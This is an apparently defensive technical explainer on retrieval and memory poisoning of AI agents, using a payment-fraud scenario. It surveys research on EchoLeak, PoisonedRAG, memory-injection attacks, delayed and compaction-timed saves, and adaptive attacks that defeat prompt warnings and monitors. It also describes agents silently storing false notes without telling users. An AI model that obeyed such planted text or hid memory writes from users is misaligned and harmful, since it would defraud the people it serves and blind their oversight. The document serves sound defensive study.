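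Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a production system. Whether it was the first depends on what counts, because *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, found in February 2024, that required the user to click a link. A phishing email made Copilot collect data from the inbox and hide it in that link. A later flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when users connected it to Gmail. *Compositional Threat Analysis* explains that the stolen data left from the service's own servers, so the victim's company might have found no trace of it on its network.

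EchoLeak needed the same two conditions as PoisonedRAG, plus a way to get the data out. Removing any of the three conditions would have stopped it. Reddy and Gujral mainly recommend that software not mix text from outside senders with a user's internal documents in the model's context. They note that Microsoft reportedly added options to keep external messages out of Copilot's searches in some situations. With those options on, Copilot may miss an email that the employee needs.

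### A quarantine pipeline

A filter that runs during a search has to finish while the user waits. One of the slower filters that Kumar and Sahaym tested took seven seconds per query on a desktop processor. Quarantine runs the checks before a document becomes searchable, so they can take an hour and involve a person.

Suppose someone saves a forged policy that allows suppliers to change their bank details by email in the shared folder from which the payment assistant's store imports files. The import job writes the document to a staging index, a separate store that the agent cannot search. Access rights have to enforce this separation. If the agent's login has no permission to read the staging index, no instruction in the agent's context can give it access.

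The software then checks the source. It records the file's hash, the upload time and the account that uploaded it, and compares the account with the list of people who may issue purchasing policy. It should take the account from the company's login system rather than rely on the author's name and date inside the file, which whoever wrote the file could have made up.

Next, the software can search the document's content for invisible characters, hidden text and sentences addressed to an AI system. It can also test for the two conditions that Zou and colleagues identified. For this test, the company keeps a list of questions that matter to it, such as whether a supplier may change bank details by email. The software asks a test copy of the assistant each question twice, with and without the new document in the store. If the search retrieves the document and the answer changes from "no" to "yes",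 a reviewer sees both answers next to the passage responsible. This test can catch a false statement that contains no suspicious wording, but only if the list includes the question the attacker has targeted.

The pipeline then promotes the document to the live index, sends it to a reviewer or rejects it. Kumar and Sahaym use the same three outcomes for their filter and derive a rule for the threshold, leaving review aside. Let p be the probability that a document is poisoned. Admitting it costs p times the harm of a poisoned document, on average, and blocking it costs (1 − p) times the harm of losing a good one. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

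p ≥ 1 / (1 + ρ)

where ρ is the harm of admitting a poisoned document divided by the harm of blocking a good one. If a forged policy would do 20 times as much harm as a missing genuine one, the pipeline should block anything with at least a 1 in 21 chance of being forged, or about 5 per cent. The difficulty is getting a reliable value for p, as the padded medical passages showed. For a store of a few hundred policies, it is more sensible to have a person read every new one.

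Larger stores need source tiers. The top tier might hold policies issued by the finance team, the middle one guidance from other departments, and the lowest anything from outside the company. A document's tier determines how it is promoted. A supplier's product catalogue might be promoted automatically, but a payment rule only with a reviewer's approval. The tier should also limit what the document can influence. When the assistant looks up whether it may pay an invoice, the software should search only the top tier, so that a sentence about bank details in a supplier's catalogue cannot supply the answer.

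Kumar and Sahaym adjust the threshold according to a source's record. With the same ρ of 20, the limit for their most trusted sources would be about 17 per cent instead of 5. They do not claim that this improves detection, because every poisoned document in their data could be identified from its source alone.

Each document also gets an expiry date. When that date passes, the software returns the document to staging until its owner confirms it. This removes outdated policies that contradict current ones and limits how long an undetected forgery can stay in use.

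Source records help with cleanup when a poisoned document gets through. Suppose the company learns in June that an intruder has been using a contractor's account since March. An administrator can use the records to delete everything that came from that account, including the passages and vectors that the software made from each file. Without them, she would have to read through the store to find the forged documents. If the software also logged which passages entered the context of each request, she can list the payments drafted using passages from that account. Deleting the documents does not remove notes that the assistant has already saved to its memory, so memory needs its own quarantine.

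### Permission checks at query time

Some genuine documents should be available only to certain users. For example, the store may hold salary data that the finance director is allowed to read but a clerk is not. If the agent searches with its own login, which has access to everything, the clerk could get the salaries by asking. The software should therefore check the user's permissions and search only the passages that user is allowed to read.

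The software should check access rights at the time of the query, because rights change. A clerk who moved to another department last week may still appear on an access list that the software copied when it indexed the documents. Ordinary code should do this check before the passages reach the model, because a model that has salaries in its context may reveal them even if it is instructed to keep them secret.

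Permission checks limit what an attacker can steal, but they do little against poisoned text. Everyone in the accounts office may read purchasing policy, so a forged policy passes the check. EchoLeak would have passed too, since the employee was entitled to read both the email and the files that leaked. The attack exploited the presence of both in one context. A company can, for example, bar confidential documents from any context that contains an outsider's email, or prevent an answer drawn from such a context from loading anything from the web.

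### Answering from each passage separately

In an ordinary RAG system, the model reads all the retrieved passages together, so one poisoned passage can affect how it treats the others. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents a defence against this called RobustRAG. It asks the model the question separately for each passage, so that a poisoned passage can corrupt only the answer drawn from it, and then combines the answers.

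The simplest way to combine the answers is a majority vote, which works for questions with a fixed set of possible answers. Each poisoned passage pushes one genuine passage out of the top k and adds at most one vote for a wrong answer. If the right answer leads among the remaining genuine passages by more votes than there are poisoned passages, the attacker cannot change the result, whatever the poisoned passages contain and even with full knowledge of the defence.

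For example, a user asks whether a supplier may change its bank details by email, and one of the k = 5 retrieved passages is poisoned. If all four genuine passages lead the model to answer "no", the right answer leads by four among them. That is more than the one vote the poisoned passage can add to "yes", so "no" still wins 4 to 1. If one genuine passage is ambiguous and yields "yes", the lead among the genuine passages shrinks to two and the final vote to 3 to 2, but the guarantee still holds.

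At best, when every genuine passage gives the right answer, the vote still gives the right answer with two poisoned passages out of five, but not with three. If all five are poisoned, the attacker wins 5 to 0 and the guarantee offers no protection. PoisonedRAG's standard attack added five poisoned passages, and on average 96 per cent of the passages the search returned were poisoned.

The vote can also fail with a single poisoned passage if few genuine ones address the question, because, as Xiang and colleagues point out, the defence needs useful genuine passages to outnumber malicious ones. Wikipedia and the web often repeat a fact many times, but a company's purchasing policy may mention changes of bank details in just one paragraph. The other three genuine passages would then yield "I don't know", leaving a tie between the real rule and the forged one. A company can partly compensate by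 letting only approved sources vote, which again depends on source tiers.

Longer answers are harder to count, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG has two methods for them. One collects keywords from the separate answers, counts how many answers contain each keyword, and has the model write a final answer from the common ones. The other adds up the probabilities that the separate runs assign to each next word. A single passage has limited influence on the total, since a probability cannot exceed 1.

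Xiang and colleagues tested the defence mainly with ten passages, one of them poisoned. On multiple-choice questions about recent news, a small open-weight model, Mistral-7B, was right 81 per cent of the time without an attack, and for 71 per cent of questions they could prove that no single poisoned passage could make it answer wrongly. With short written answers and the keyword method, the figures were 71 and 38 per cent. The proof covers the worst possible attack. Actual attacks did less damage, succeeding at most 15 per cent of the time on the question-answering tests. When five of the ten passages were poisoned, the proven share fell to zero. The defence took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG.

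Answering from each passage separately also works only when a single passage can settle the question. To decide whether a payment needs a second signature, for example, the assistant might have to combine a limit in one document with an exception in another. Xiang and colleagues leave such questions to future work. Their software can put several passages in each group, but this reduces the number of votes and weakens the guarantee.

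*RAGSentinel* (2026) offers a certified defence based on what its title calls geometric consensus, and compares it with RobustRAG and four others under three poisoning attacks. Voting and filtering complement each other. An attacker who adds many similar passages can win the vote, but gives filters like TrustRAG a pattern to find. Adding only one passage avoids creating that pattern, but the attacker then loses the vote wherever several genuine passages agree.

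### False facts, later edits and delay

The forged policy, like the email announcing that Northgate has changed banks, contains no instruction to detect. Marking retrieved text as data would not help, because the assistant is supposed to use policy documents as data. False facts can also work better than commands. When Zou and colleagues replaced their false passages with instructions to give the wrong answer, the attack's success rate on the Wikipedia store fell from 97 to 62 per cent.

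An attacker can make a false fact even harder to detect by taking a genuine passage and changing only the detail that matters. Kumar and Sahaym tried this and also matched the passages to the normal length. Their filter then missed 95 per cent of the poisoned passages in the general store and all of them in the medical one, and the search still returned most of the poisoned passages. Kumar and Sahaym do not claim to address fluent falsehoods from a legitimate source. CorruptRAG's passages present the false answer as a correction based on newer data, and a genuine policy update reads the same way. The only way to tell the two apart is to know the policy or check with the team that issued it.

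Approval also covers only the text that existed at the time. If the store synchronises with a shared folder or a public website, an attacker can wait for approval and then edit the document. Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that attackers could maliciously edit 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's articles. As with tool descriptions, the store should serve its own copy of the approved text and send any new version back to staging when the hash changes. This doesn't help if the account that edits the document belongs to the person who approves it.

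Each of these checks delays new information. While a revised policy waits in staging, the assistant works from the old one. If the company has just lowered the threshold for a second signature from £5,000 to £3,000, the assistant will draft a £4,200 payment without asking for a second signature until a reviewer approves the update. The company could release changes that tighten a rule faster than changes that relax one, since a wrongly tightened rule would usually delay a payment rather than send it to a thief. An attacker could still use false restrictions to disrupt payments, so even the faster route needs a check on the source.

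Quarantine suits policies, which change a few times a year and have an owner who can vouch for them, but some content can't be delayed. The assistant has to read invoices on the day they arrive, and Copilot's users expect it to find this morning's email. A supplier's email must therefore reach the model without a person checking it first, so the company's protection depends on what the software lets the model do after reading it.

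## How does a false memory get stored and keep acting?

The payment assistant can save a note about an email it reads. If the email was fraudulent, the note can mislead the assistant weeks later, when the email is no longer in the context and the clerk has forgotten it. Memory poisoning means causing an agent to save false or hostile content that influences later sessions. The attack works only if the agent writes the note, loads it in a later session and acts on it.

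### Facts, experiences and procedures

Dash and colleagues divide long-term memory into three types. Factual memory holds statements about the user or the world, such as the last digits of Northgate's account number. Experience memory records what the agent did and how it turned out, so the agent can repeat what worked. For example, the assistant might record that a Northgate invoice had no order number and that a mailbox search found the number. Procedural memory holds the steps for a kind of task, such as preparing a payment in a foreign currency, and the agent follows them for each matching task.

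A fraudster can target any of the three. A false fact would replace the account number ending in 4417 with his own. A false experience would record that the assistant accepted new bank details by email in March and that the payment went through without trouble. A false procedure would tell the assistant to take bank details from the supplier's latest email. Dash and colleagues consider procedures the most dangerous target because they directly control what the agent does. A false procedure can also do wider damage, since it affects payments to every supplier rather than just Northgate.

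### Four ways to write a note

Dash and colleagues identify four channels through which agents write to long-term memory. The simplest is an explicit instruction. For example, a clerk tells the assistant to remember that Northgate now invoices quarterly, and the assistant saves this. But a fraudster can send an email telling the assistant to remember a new account number for Northgate, and the model may obey him as it would obey the clerk. In a delayed version, the email asks the assistant to save the number when the clerk next says something like "yes" or "thanks". She will probably be replying to something else, but the save will appear to follow from her own words.

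In the other three channels, the model decides what to save. One is a standing save policy, a line in the system prompt that tells the agent to keep relevant information. The payment assistant's prompt might tell it to save useful details about suppliers. If a fraudster then emails that Northgate has changed banks, the assistant follows its operator's instruction and saves the new account number without the fraudster having to ask.

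The third channel is compaction. When a session becomes too long for the context window, the software has the model condense it, and the agent may save part of the result. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), OpenClaw runs a silent extra turn shortly before compaction that prompts the agent to write lasting notes. Suppose a clerk works through forty invoices in one session, and several of the fraudster's emails and attachments mention the new account number in different words. The model may treat the repeated number as important and keep it. The note then states that the account is Northgate's, without mentioning that the number came from a stranger's email. Dash and colleagues point out that an attacker can also control the timing by making a document long enough to trigger compaction while his text is still in the context.

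Some agents, including HERMES, also turn a finished task into a reusable skill. Suppose a fraudster emails the accounts office asking it to confirm new bank details on a web form, the assistant fills in the form, and the payment draft goes through. The assistant might save the whole sequence as its procedure for changed bank details, including the step of filling in the fraudster's form. HERMES can revise its skills after using them. Dash and colleagues warn that HERMES treats every step that ran without an error as sound, so later revisions keep the bad step and build on it.

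### How much access an attack assumes

Some well-known attacks on memory require more access than a stranger with an email address has. According to Dash and colleagues, AgentPoison, from 2024, requires direct access to the memory. For the payment assistant, the attacker would have to be an administrator or someone who has broken into the database.

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) presents MINJA, an attack that a user can carry out just by sending the agent queries, without direct access to its database. The attack can harm other people only if they share the agent's memory with the attacker, as they would if a customer service agent kept one memory for all customers. In the payment company, the attacker would have to be a member of staff.

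The attacker in *MemoryGraft* (2025) needs write access to a file that the agent will read, such as a software project's README, and fills it with fake records of past successes. The agent saves these records as experience, retrieves them when it gets a similar task, and copies the unsafe procedure they describe. The attack works without a trigger phrase. An attachment or a document in a shared folder could be used the same way against the payment assistant.

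### Demonstrations by researchers

Dash and colleagues cite two 2025 reports on commercial systems. Security researcher Johann Rehberger wrote one about Google's Gemini. The other, by Unit 42, the research group of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, covers Amazon Bedrock, a service for building AI applications. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) cite the Unit 42 report as evidence that malicious web pages can corrupt an agent's memory in realistic conditions.

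Cisco's compromise of Claude Code began with a package install that the developer approved. JavaScript packages can run their own scripts during installation, which is a long-known way to attack programmers. The script in this package overwrote the memory file of every project on the machine. It also added a hook that ran before each prompt and put its output into the model's context. Turning off automatic memory would not have helped, because the script also made the command that starts Claude Code turn memory back on.

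The version that Cisco tested loaded the first 200 lines of a memory file into the system prompt. The researchers first planted a harmless rule telling Claude to begin every answer with a set phrase, and Claude followed it each time. They then planted bad security advice and asked where to store an API key, a password that one program uses to access another. Claude recommended, without any warning, putting the key directly in the project's source code, where anyone with a copy could read it.

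Claude Code stopped placing user memories in the system prompt in version 2.1.50. Anthropic also told Cisco that it considers the user of a machine fully trusted. By design, scripts running under the user's account may change settings and memories, and users are responsible for checking the packages they install. This is reasonable for the break-in itself, because a script that can rewrite memory files can usually also read the developer's passwords. But memory also gave the attacker a way to keep influencing the model after the break-in, and a security tool that detects malicious programs may not flag a text file of bad programming advice. Version 2.1.50 gives such a file less authority over the model, but a script can still edit it.

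### An email that changes memory unnoticed

The experiment closest to the payment assistant case is by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*. They put one hostile email among ordinary ones in an inbox on a real email server and had an agent process the inbox, either at a user's request (foreground runs) or when a scheduler started it with no user present (background runs). The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the agent saved the false note, its visible reply gave no sign of this, and the note changed its behaviour in a new session.

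The researchers trained a language model to write the hostile emails. They trained it on a simplified agent they had built, so it could learn from its failures without contacting a victim, and then gave it one attempt at each test case. Over 56 cases, the whole attack succeeded against GPT-5.4 in 87.5 per cent of background runs and 75.0 per cent of foreground runs. Against Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 71.4 and 48.2 per cent. Simple emails telling the agent to silently save a note never got anything into memory on either model, so a company that tested its assistant only with emails like these would wrongly conclude that it was safe.

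The success rates probably overstate how often an arbitrary false note would cause harm. Zhang and colleagues started with 200 cases, put each false note directly into GPT-5.4's memory, and kept only the 108 in which it changed the agent's behaviour as intended. This selection matters less for the write rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker's content gets into memory. For GPT-5.4, that rate was about 95 per cent in both kinds of run.

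Secrecy was the weakest part of the attack. When the researchers had the user ask the agent to report what it had checked and done, the success rate for GPT-5.4 in OpenClaw fell from 75.0 to 1.8 per cent, mostly because the replies revealed the save. But the agent still saved the note in 67.9 per cent of cases, so the user had to read the report and delete it from memory. In background runs the user may not get a report, because the software can hold back routine messages. Another model, MiniMax-M2.5, revealed the attack in most foreground runs because it included its reasoning in its replies. Zhang and colleagues expect this accidental protection to disappear as agents get better at working without commentary.

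Existing defences failed against many of the attacks. A detector that inspected each incoming email missed 92 per cent of the hostile ones. A monitor that examined the full record of the agent's actions missed 93 per cent of the attacks on OpenClaw and 40 per cent of those on Claude's agent software. A model trained to ignore instructions in outside content saved the false note in 49 per cent of cases.

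### Attempts in the wild

Outside research, the clearest evidence of people trying to poison memory comes from marketing. Over 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic. They found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, meant to plant a recommendation in an assistant's memory. Many were behind website buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking the button opened the reader's own assistant with a message already filled in, containing instructions to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. All 31 were real businesses, and one sold security products. Ready-made software for building such buttons was available to them.

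These were attempts, and Microsoft says their effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour.

The technique still matters to the payment company because the instruction appears in the box where the user types, so the software labels it as the user's message. A rule that accepts requests from the clerk and distrusts text in documents would let it through. A fraudster could email an invoice with a button that offers to check the invoice with AI. If the clerk clicked it, the assistant would receive the fraudster's note as a message from her.

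In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the IT company Conscia, says that attackers do not yet use memory poisoning widely and that most examples come from security researchers. Microsoft's finding is consistent with this, since the companies wanted recommendations and did not steal anything. But Kasabji also notes that an attack may not involve the malware, stolen passwords or compromised accounts that conventional security tools look for. The lack of known thefts is therefore weaker evidence than it would be for an attack that leaves such traces.

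### From a saved note to a wrong action

Pulipaka and colleagues measured the writing, retrieval and use of false memories separately. They created 700 pairs, each consisting of a document and a false note. The documents came from 15 sources, including news articles, court cases, emails and program code. In 500 pairs, the note concerned the user's beliefs, preferences or circumstances, such as loyalty to a brand or a large debt. In the other 200, the note was meant to trigger an action, such as sending backups to an outside address. The attacker controlled only the document and used one reusable wording for every note, which the researchers had refined by automated trial and error on a smaller model.

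They tested six models. The table gives the write rate when the model itself decides what to save. It also gives the use rate, which is the share of later sessions in which the note influenced the agent, here for requests on a related subject with the note already in the context. The last two columns give the success rate of the whole chain for related requests, including attempts in which the agent never wrote the note.

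| Model | Written: belief | Written: action | Used: belief | Used: action | Whole chain: belief | Whole chain: action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 42% | 83% | 41.0% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 54% | 79% | 58.0% | 65.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 69% | 60% | 52.0% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 83% | 89% | 73.9% | 60.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 78% | 82% | 69.0% | 66.0% |
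| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 85% | 80% | not given | not given |

Pulipaka and colleagues calculated the whole chain from a separate set of counts, so the other columns do not multiply to give it. For GPT-5.4 and action notes, those counts were 81.0 per cent written, 90.1 per cent of the written notes retrieved, and 86.3 per cent of the retrieved notes used:

0.810 × 0.901 × 0.863 = 0.630

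The paper's introduction lists 60 to 89 per cent as the rate at which agents retrieved false notes in later sessions, but its results show that this is how often they used action notes after retrieving them. Agents retrieved those notes 94 to 98 per cent of the time.

The subject of the later request made the largest difference. In these tests a separate model chose which notes to load. It loaded the false belief notes for 90 to 95 per cent of related requests but only 3 to 8 per cent of unrelated ones. It loaded action notes for 13 to 18 per cent of unrelated requests. Even when the researchers placed the false note in the context of an unrelated request, it influenced the agent in at most 17 per cent of sessions. For unrelated requests, the whole chain succeeded at most 5 per cent of the time. A false note about Northgate's bank account is therefore likely to go unused while the clerk asks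 about other suppliers and to take effect when she pays Northgate, so checking the assistant on a few random tasks would probably not reveal it.

The way the software searches memory can weaken this pattern. Pulipaka and colleagues also tried a vector search that always returned the closest notes, even when the match was poor. The false belief note appeared for 34 to 44 per cent of unrelated requests when the search returned 15 notes, and for 3 to 6 per cent when it returned five. False action notes appeared for at least 98 per cent of unrelated requests at either setting, because they read much like ordinary work requests. An attacker can also reword a note to resemble the questions he expects the user to ask, which makes the search more likely to return it.

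Claude Sonnet 4.6 was by far the most resistant to action notes, but mainly because it rarely saved them. It saved 6.5 per cent of them, yet acted on 60 per cent when the researchers put them in its context alongside a related request. In the separate counts, it saved only three of 100 action notes and later acted on all three. Its resistance would therefore help much less against a note that entered memory another way, such as through an administrator's edit or a different model that shares the same store.

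The write rate also depends on the software around the model. GPT-5.5 saved fewer false notes when the researchers presented documents and memory tools the way Claude's or Gemini's software does. When a separate memory manager did the saving, every model's write rate fell, and the rate for action notes ranged from 5.5 per cent with Claude to 82.5 per cent with DeepSeek. Claude still saved comparatively few action notes under more permissive software, and the researchers think its safety training may be the reason.

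With the false note already stored, agents doing financial analysis carried out or attempted the attacker's action in 32 of 54 sessions (59 per cent), compared with an average of 45.5 per cent across all the agent tests. The 54 sessions mixed related and unrelated requests.

Pulipaka and colleagues then tried some attacks by hand on the products' public websites. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false note in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi in 22 of 25, so the weakness exists in the live products and not only in the researchers' copies, some of which relied on leaked or reconstructed system prompts. These rates don't measure how often a new attack would succeed, because the researchers had picked attacks that had already worked.

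### Why the agent trusts its notes

When a false note looks like a preference or a rule for the job, the model can follow it while still appearing to do what the user asked. Pulipaka and colleagues consider this the main reason false notes work. For example, if a clerk asks for a draft payment, the model can follow a false note and put the wrong account on the draft, but still appear to have completed the request.

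*ZoneClaw* (2026) measured how much weight an agent gives such a rule. The researchers planted a convention in OpenClaw's memory that documents should include a short review of risks and assumptions. The agent followed it in 14 of 30 tasks, and in none when the memory was clean. It never followed the convention when an instruction in the user's request overrode it. Adding a policy to memory against unrequested additions reduced the number of tasks from 14 to four. The agent therefore put the user's wishes above its notes, but a user can only overrule a note she knows about, and a clerk who thinks the assistant has the right account number has no reason to mention it.

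In attacks recorded in *MemSecBench* (2026), agents stored and acted on false memories through what looked like ordinary operations. In one, OpenClaw saved an instruction about sharing information as "Rule 6" in its long-term memory file. A later maintenance request matched some of the rule's words, so the search returned it and the agent carried it out through its normal sharing workflow. In another, Hermes stored a rule that it need not ask for confirmation again. When it later skipped the confirmation, it cited the database record that contained the rule. The citation shows that the record exists but doesn't identify who put it there.

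How long a note influences an agent depends partly on where the agent saves it. When Zhang and colleagues trained their attack, they gave full credit for notes in files that the agent loads every time, and a fifth of that for notes in logs that only a search would find. According to *Agents of Chaos*, OpenClaw has both. It keeps daily logs and a separate file of long-term facts and preferences, and it loads that file into every private session. But Dash and colleagues say OpenClaw loads memory only when the agent searches for it, so the behaviour may differ between versions or settings. An operator should check which files its own installation loads.

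*Bad Memory* (2026) found that attack success and persistence varied substantially between systems, models, attackers' goals and sequences of sessions. The payment company therefore cannot use a figure for OpenClaw as an estimate for its own assistant.

### Warnings in the prompt

The simplest defence is to tell the model not to follow instructions in a document to save something to memory. Pulipaka and colleagues tested four versions. The first added a short warning to the system prompt. For the second, an automated process repeatedly rewrote the warning based on where it had failed. The third put markers around each document to label it as untrusted and repeated the warning after the document. The fourth combined the short warning with the markers.

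They also tested an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence, by repeating their trial-and-error search with the defence switched on. Against the markers, the search found text that imitated them, so the model could not easily tell where the document ended. The table shows write rates for belief notes, first for the original attack and then for the adaptive one.

| Defence | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
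|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short warning | 96.8 / 93.2% | 94.6 / 90.4% | 21.0 / 6.6% | 0 / 0% | 86.6 / 98.8% | 89.4 / 96.6% |
| Optimised warning | 0 / 2.6% | 1.2 / 15.2% | 0 / 0% | 0 / 0% | 6.2 / 64.6% | 0.4 / 25.2% |
| Markers | 69.6 / 84.0% | 4.6 / 4.8% | 0 / 0% | 0 / 0% | 4.8 / 3.2% | 78.8 / 67.4% |
| Short warning and markers | 16.0 / 26.4% | 1.8 / 2.6% | 0 / 0% | 0 / 0.2% | 3.4 / 3.0% | 68.2 / 56.4% |

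No version of the defence protected all six models. The optimised warning was almost perfect against the original attack, but the adaptive attack got past it on Kimi in nearly two-thirds of cases. On DeepSeek, the adaptive attack succeeded in 21.8 per cent of cases according to the paper's text and 25.2 per cent according to its table, compared with 0.4 per cent for the original attack. The markers worked well on Kimi but badly on DeepSeek, so a company that changes its model has to retest its defence.

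In several cells of the table, the adaptive attack did worse than the original. The researchers had adapted it on a model that isn't among the six in the table, so an attacker who could practise on the target model might exceed these figures.

The optimised warning instructs the model to save something only when the user asks for it in their own typed message. In a test with 60 direct requests, GPT-5.4 and an earlier version of Kimi still saved everything the user asked them to. But the warning rules out a standing save policy, so the payment assistant could no longer save supplier details from what it reads. It also doesn't cover the buttons Microsoft found, which insert a request into the user's own message.

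Pulipaka and colleagues also had some success with detection. A model that scanned documents for inserted instructions located them with a score above 0.96 out of 1. Simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity could also separate poisoned documents from clean ones, after as few as 125 training examples. Only someone who runs the model can use the second method, since it needs access to the model's internals. Every attack in these tests contained an inserted instruction, either to save something or, in some of the scanner's tests, to do something more general, such as override earlier instructions. An email that merely announces Northgate's new bank details contains no instruction, so the results are weak evidence of whether a scanner or a warning would keep the new account number out of the assistant's memory.

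## How can memory writes be restricted and poisoned memory rolled back?

Warnings in the prompt still leave the model in control of what it saves. A company can instead place ordinary software between the model and the memory database to accept or reject each note before it is stored. Dash and colleagues found that agents typically have no such check, so anything the model tries to save goes straight into memory.

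### One proposed note, step by step

On 3 March the payment assistant opens an email in which a fraudster, posing as the supplier Northgate Packaging, gives a new bank account and a new telephone number for Northgate's accounts department. The company phones suppliers about new bank details, so the fraudster includes the new number to receive that call himself. The model proposes a note for each change.

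To write to memory, the model calls a tool that passes its text to a small program, here called the gateway. Only the gateway's login can write to the memory database. The agent's other tools must not be able to bypass the gateway. If the notes are ordinary files and the agent has a file-editing tool, the model can change them directly. Any script that runs under the same account can also change them, as Cisco's researchers showed with Claude Code.

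The gateway first checks each note's type against a list of what the assistant may remember. The list includes contacts, invoicing dates and preferred languages, but not bank details, payment limits, procedures or exemptions from checks. Dash and colleagues consider a precise limit like this the simplest first line of defence. The company now keeps account numbers in a supplier register that only accounts staff can edit, so the gateway rejects the first note. The telephone number is a contact detail, so the gateway passes it to the next step.

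The gateway labels each note with its source, using its own records of the session, the open email and its sender. It should not rely on the model for this label, because a model cannot reliably identify which part of a mixed context a statement came from. When the context holds several sources, such as a clerk's request, two emails and a policy passage, the cautious rule is to give the note the label of the least trusted one. Once the assistant has opened a stranger's email, every note it then proposes in that session counts as outside material, even if it records a fact that the clerk typed. The clerk therefore needs another way to save facts, such as a form that sends her text to the gateway without passing through the model.

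The gateway then validates the note by checking the number's format and searching for existing notes on the same detail. It finds one that a clerk entered in January, but the number in that note ends in 2260 and the new one ends in 7781. According to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, the security company Forcepoint has proposed also raising a note's risk score if it contains wording meant to shape future behaviour, such as "from now on", or introduces a contact, vendor or web domain new to the system.

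Because the two numbers conflict, the gateway puts the new note in quarantine, a table that the agent's login cannot read. A clerk sees both numbers side by side, with the sender's address and the sentence from the email. She should call the old number before approving the new one. She should approve it with a button in the company's own software, because a "yes" in the chat could set off an instruction hidden in the email. The company should keep these requests rare, since a clerk who must confirm forty trivial notes a day will stop reading them.

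Each approved note gets a review date because its contents may expire. In a *MemSecBench* example similar to the payment assistant, a supplier's onboarding document contains a payment procedure valid only until 30 June. The agent saves the procedure without the date, and on 13 July it sends a payment to an obsolete account. When the review date passes, the gateway returns the note to quarantine, as the retrieval store does with an expired policy.

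When the assistant searches its memory, the software returns only approved, unexpired notes that have not been revoked. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) suggests similarly checking that records are valid before the agent sees them. The software can also limit what each source influences. A contact name from a supplier's email may appear in the greeting of a reply, but the phone number to call about new bank details should come only from a note that staff entered or confirmed.

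While the telephone number waits in quarantine, its record looks like this.

| Field | Value | Who or what fills it in |
|---|---|---|
| Entry number | 5 | Gateway |
| Type | Supplier contact, telephone | Model proposes, gateway checks against the list |
| Value | Northgate accounts department, number ending in 7781 | Model |
| Source | Email of 3 March, with sender's address and message ID | Mail system |
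| Source class | Outside, sender not in the supplier register | Gateway |
| Derived from | No earlier entries | Gateway |
| Conflicts with | Entry 1, number ending in 2260 | Gateway |
| Status | Quarantined | Gateway |
| Confirmed by | Empty | Clerk's login |
| Review date | 3 June | Gateway |

The model supplies only the type and the value. A persuasive email can therefore affect the note's content, but not which source is recorded or whether the agent may read the note. If the model filled in those fields too, an email could get it to record that a clerk had confirmed the number. A rule in the system prompt has a similar weakness, since adaptive attacks got past such rules on several models. The gateway enforces permission through a condition in program code, which doesn't follow instructions in emails. But the gateway can't verify that the number is Northgate's, so the clerk's call still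 matters.

### How much difference a write policy makes

Dash and colleagues built a benchmark, MPBench, to measure how often agents store hostile content and act on it later. It has 3,240 attack cases, covering six kinds of attack and seven kinds of work, such as email and file handling. They ran OpenClaw and HERMES with default settings and the same model, GPT-OSS-120B. After each task, a separate model checked whether the hostile instruction, or a paraphrase of it, was in memory. They then made a related request in a new session to see whether the agent acted on the instruction. The use rate in the table counts only cases in which the agent had stored the instruction.

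| Attack | OpenClaw: written | OpenClaw: used | HERMES: written | HERMES: used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command to save | 18.25% | 44.23% | 42.67% | 86.33% |
| Command that waits for the user's "yes" | 67.89% | 13.79% | 76.00% | 92.76% |
| Repetition before compaction | 45.10% | 11.31% | 85.17% | 69.86% |
| Plausible false fact | 8.33% | 5.93% | 64.50% | 42.12% |
| False record of a past success | 31.67% | 11.72% | 73.33% | 35.45% |
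| Poisoned skill | not supported | not supported | 58.33% | 61.67% |
| Average | 34.25% | 17.40% | 66.67% | 64.70% |

HERMES's average write rate includes an attack that OpenClaw's design rules out. Without that attack, it would be slightly higher, at 68.33 per cent. The largest gap is for plausible false facts, such as a note giving the fraudster's telephone number.

Dash and colleagues attribute much of the difference to HERMES's more permissive policy on what to save. But HERMES also compacts its memory at 2,200 characters, a threshold that hostile text reaches easily, so the write rates don't isolate the policy's effect. The use rates isolate it even less, because HERMES loads its saved memory into every session, while OpenClaw has to search for it. Multiplying the write and use rates for each attack and averaging the results shows that about 5 per cent of attacks ran from start to finish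 on OpenClaw and 43 per cent on HERMES. Retrieval accounts for an unknown part of that gap. Measuring the policy's effect alone would require running the same agent twice and changing only the policy.

The test conditions also differed from the payment assistant's. In the email test, the researchers pasted the hostile message next to the user's request and told the agent to treat it as untrusted, whereas a real agent would fetch the email with a tool.

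They also tested four prompt-injection detectors, using 2,997 harmless examples to measure false alarms. The explicit attacks in this table contain recognisable commands or repetition, while the plausible ones read like ordinary facts, records or procedures.

| Detector | Caught: explicit | Caught: plausible | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 51.67% | 18.34% | 0.33% |
| DataFilter | 28.86% | 10.74% | 53.33% |
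| CommandSans | 68.33% | 28.34% | 45.00% |
| PromptArmor | 84.44% | 42.50% | 1.00% |

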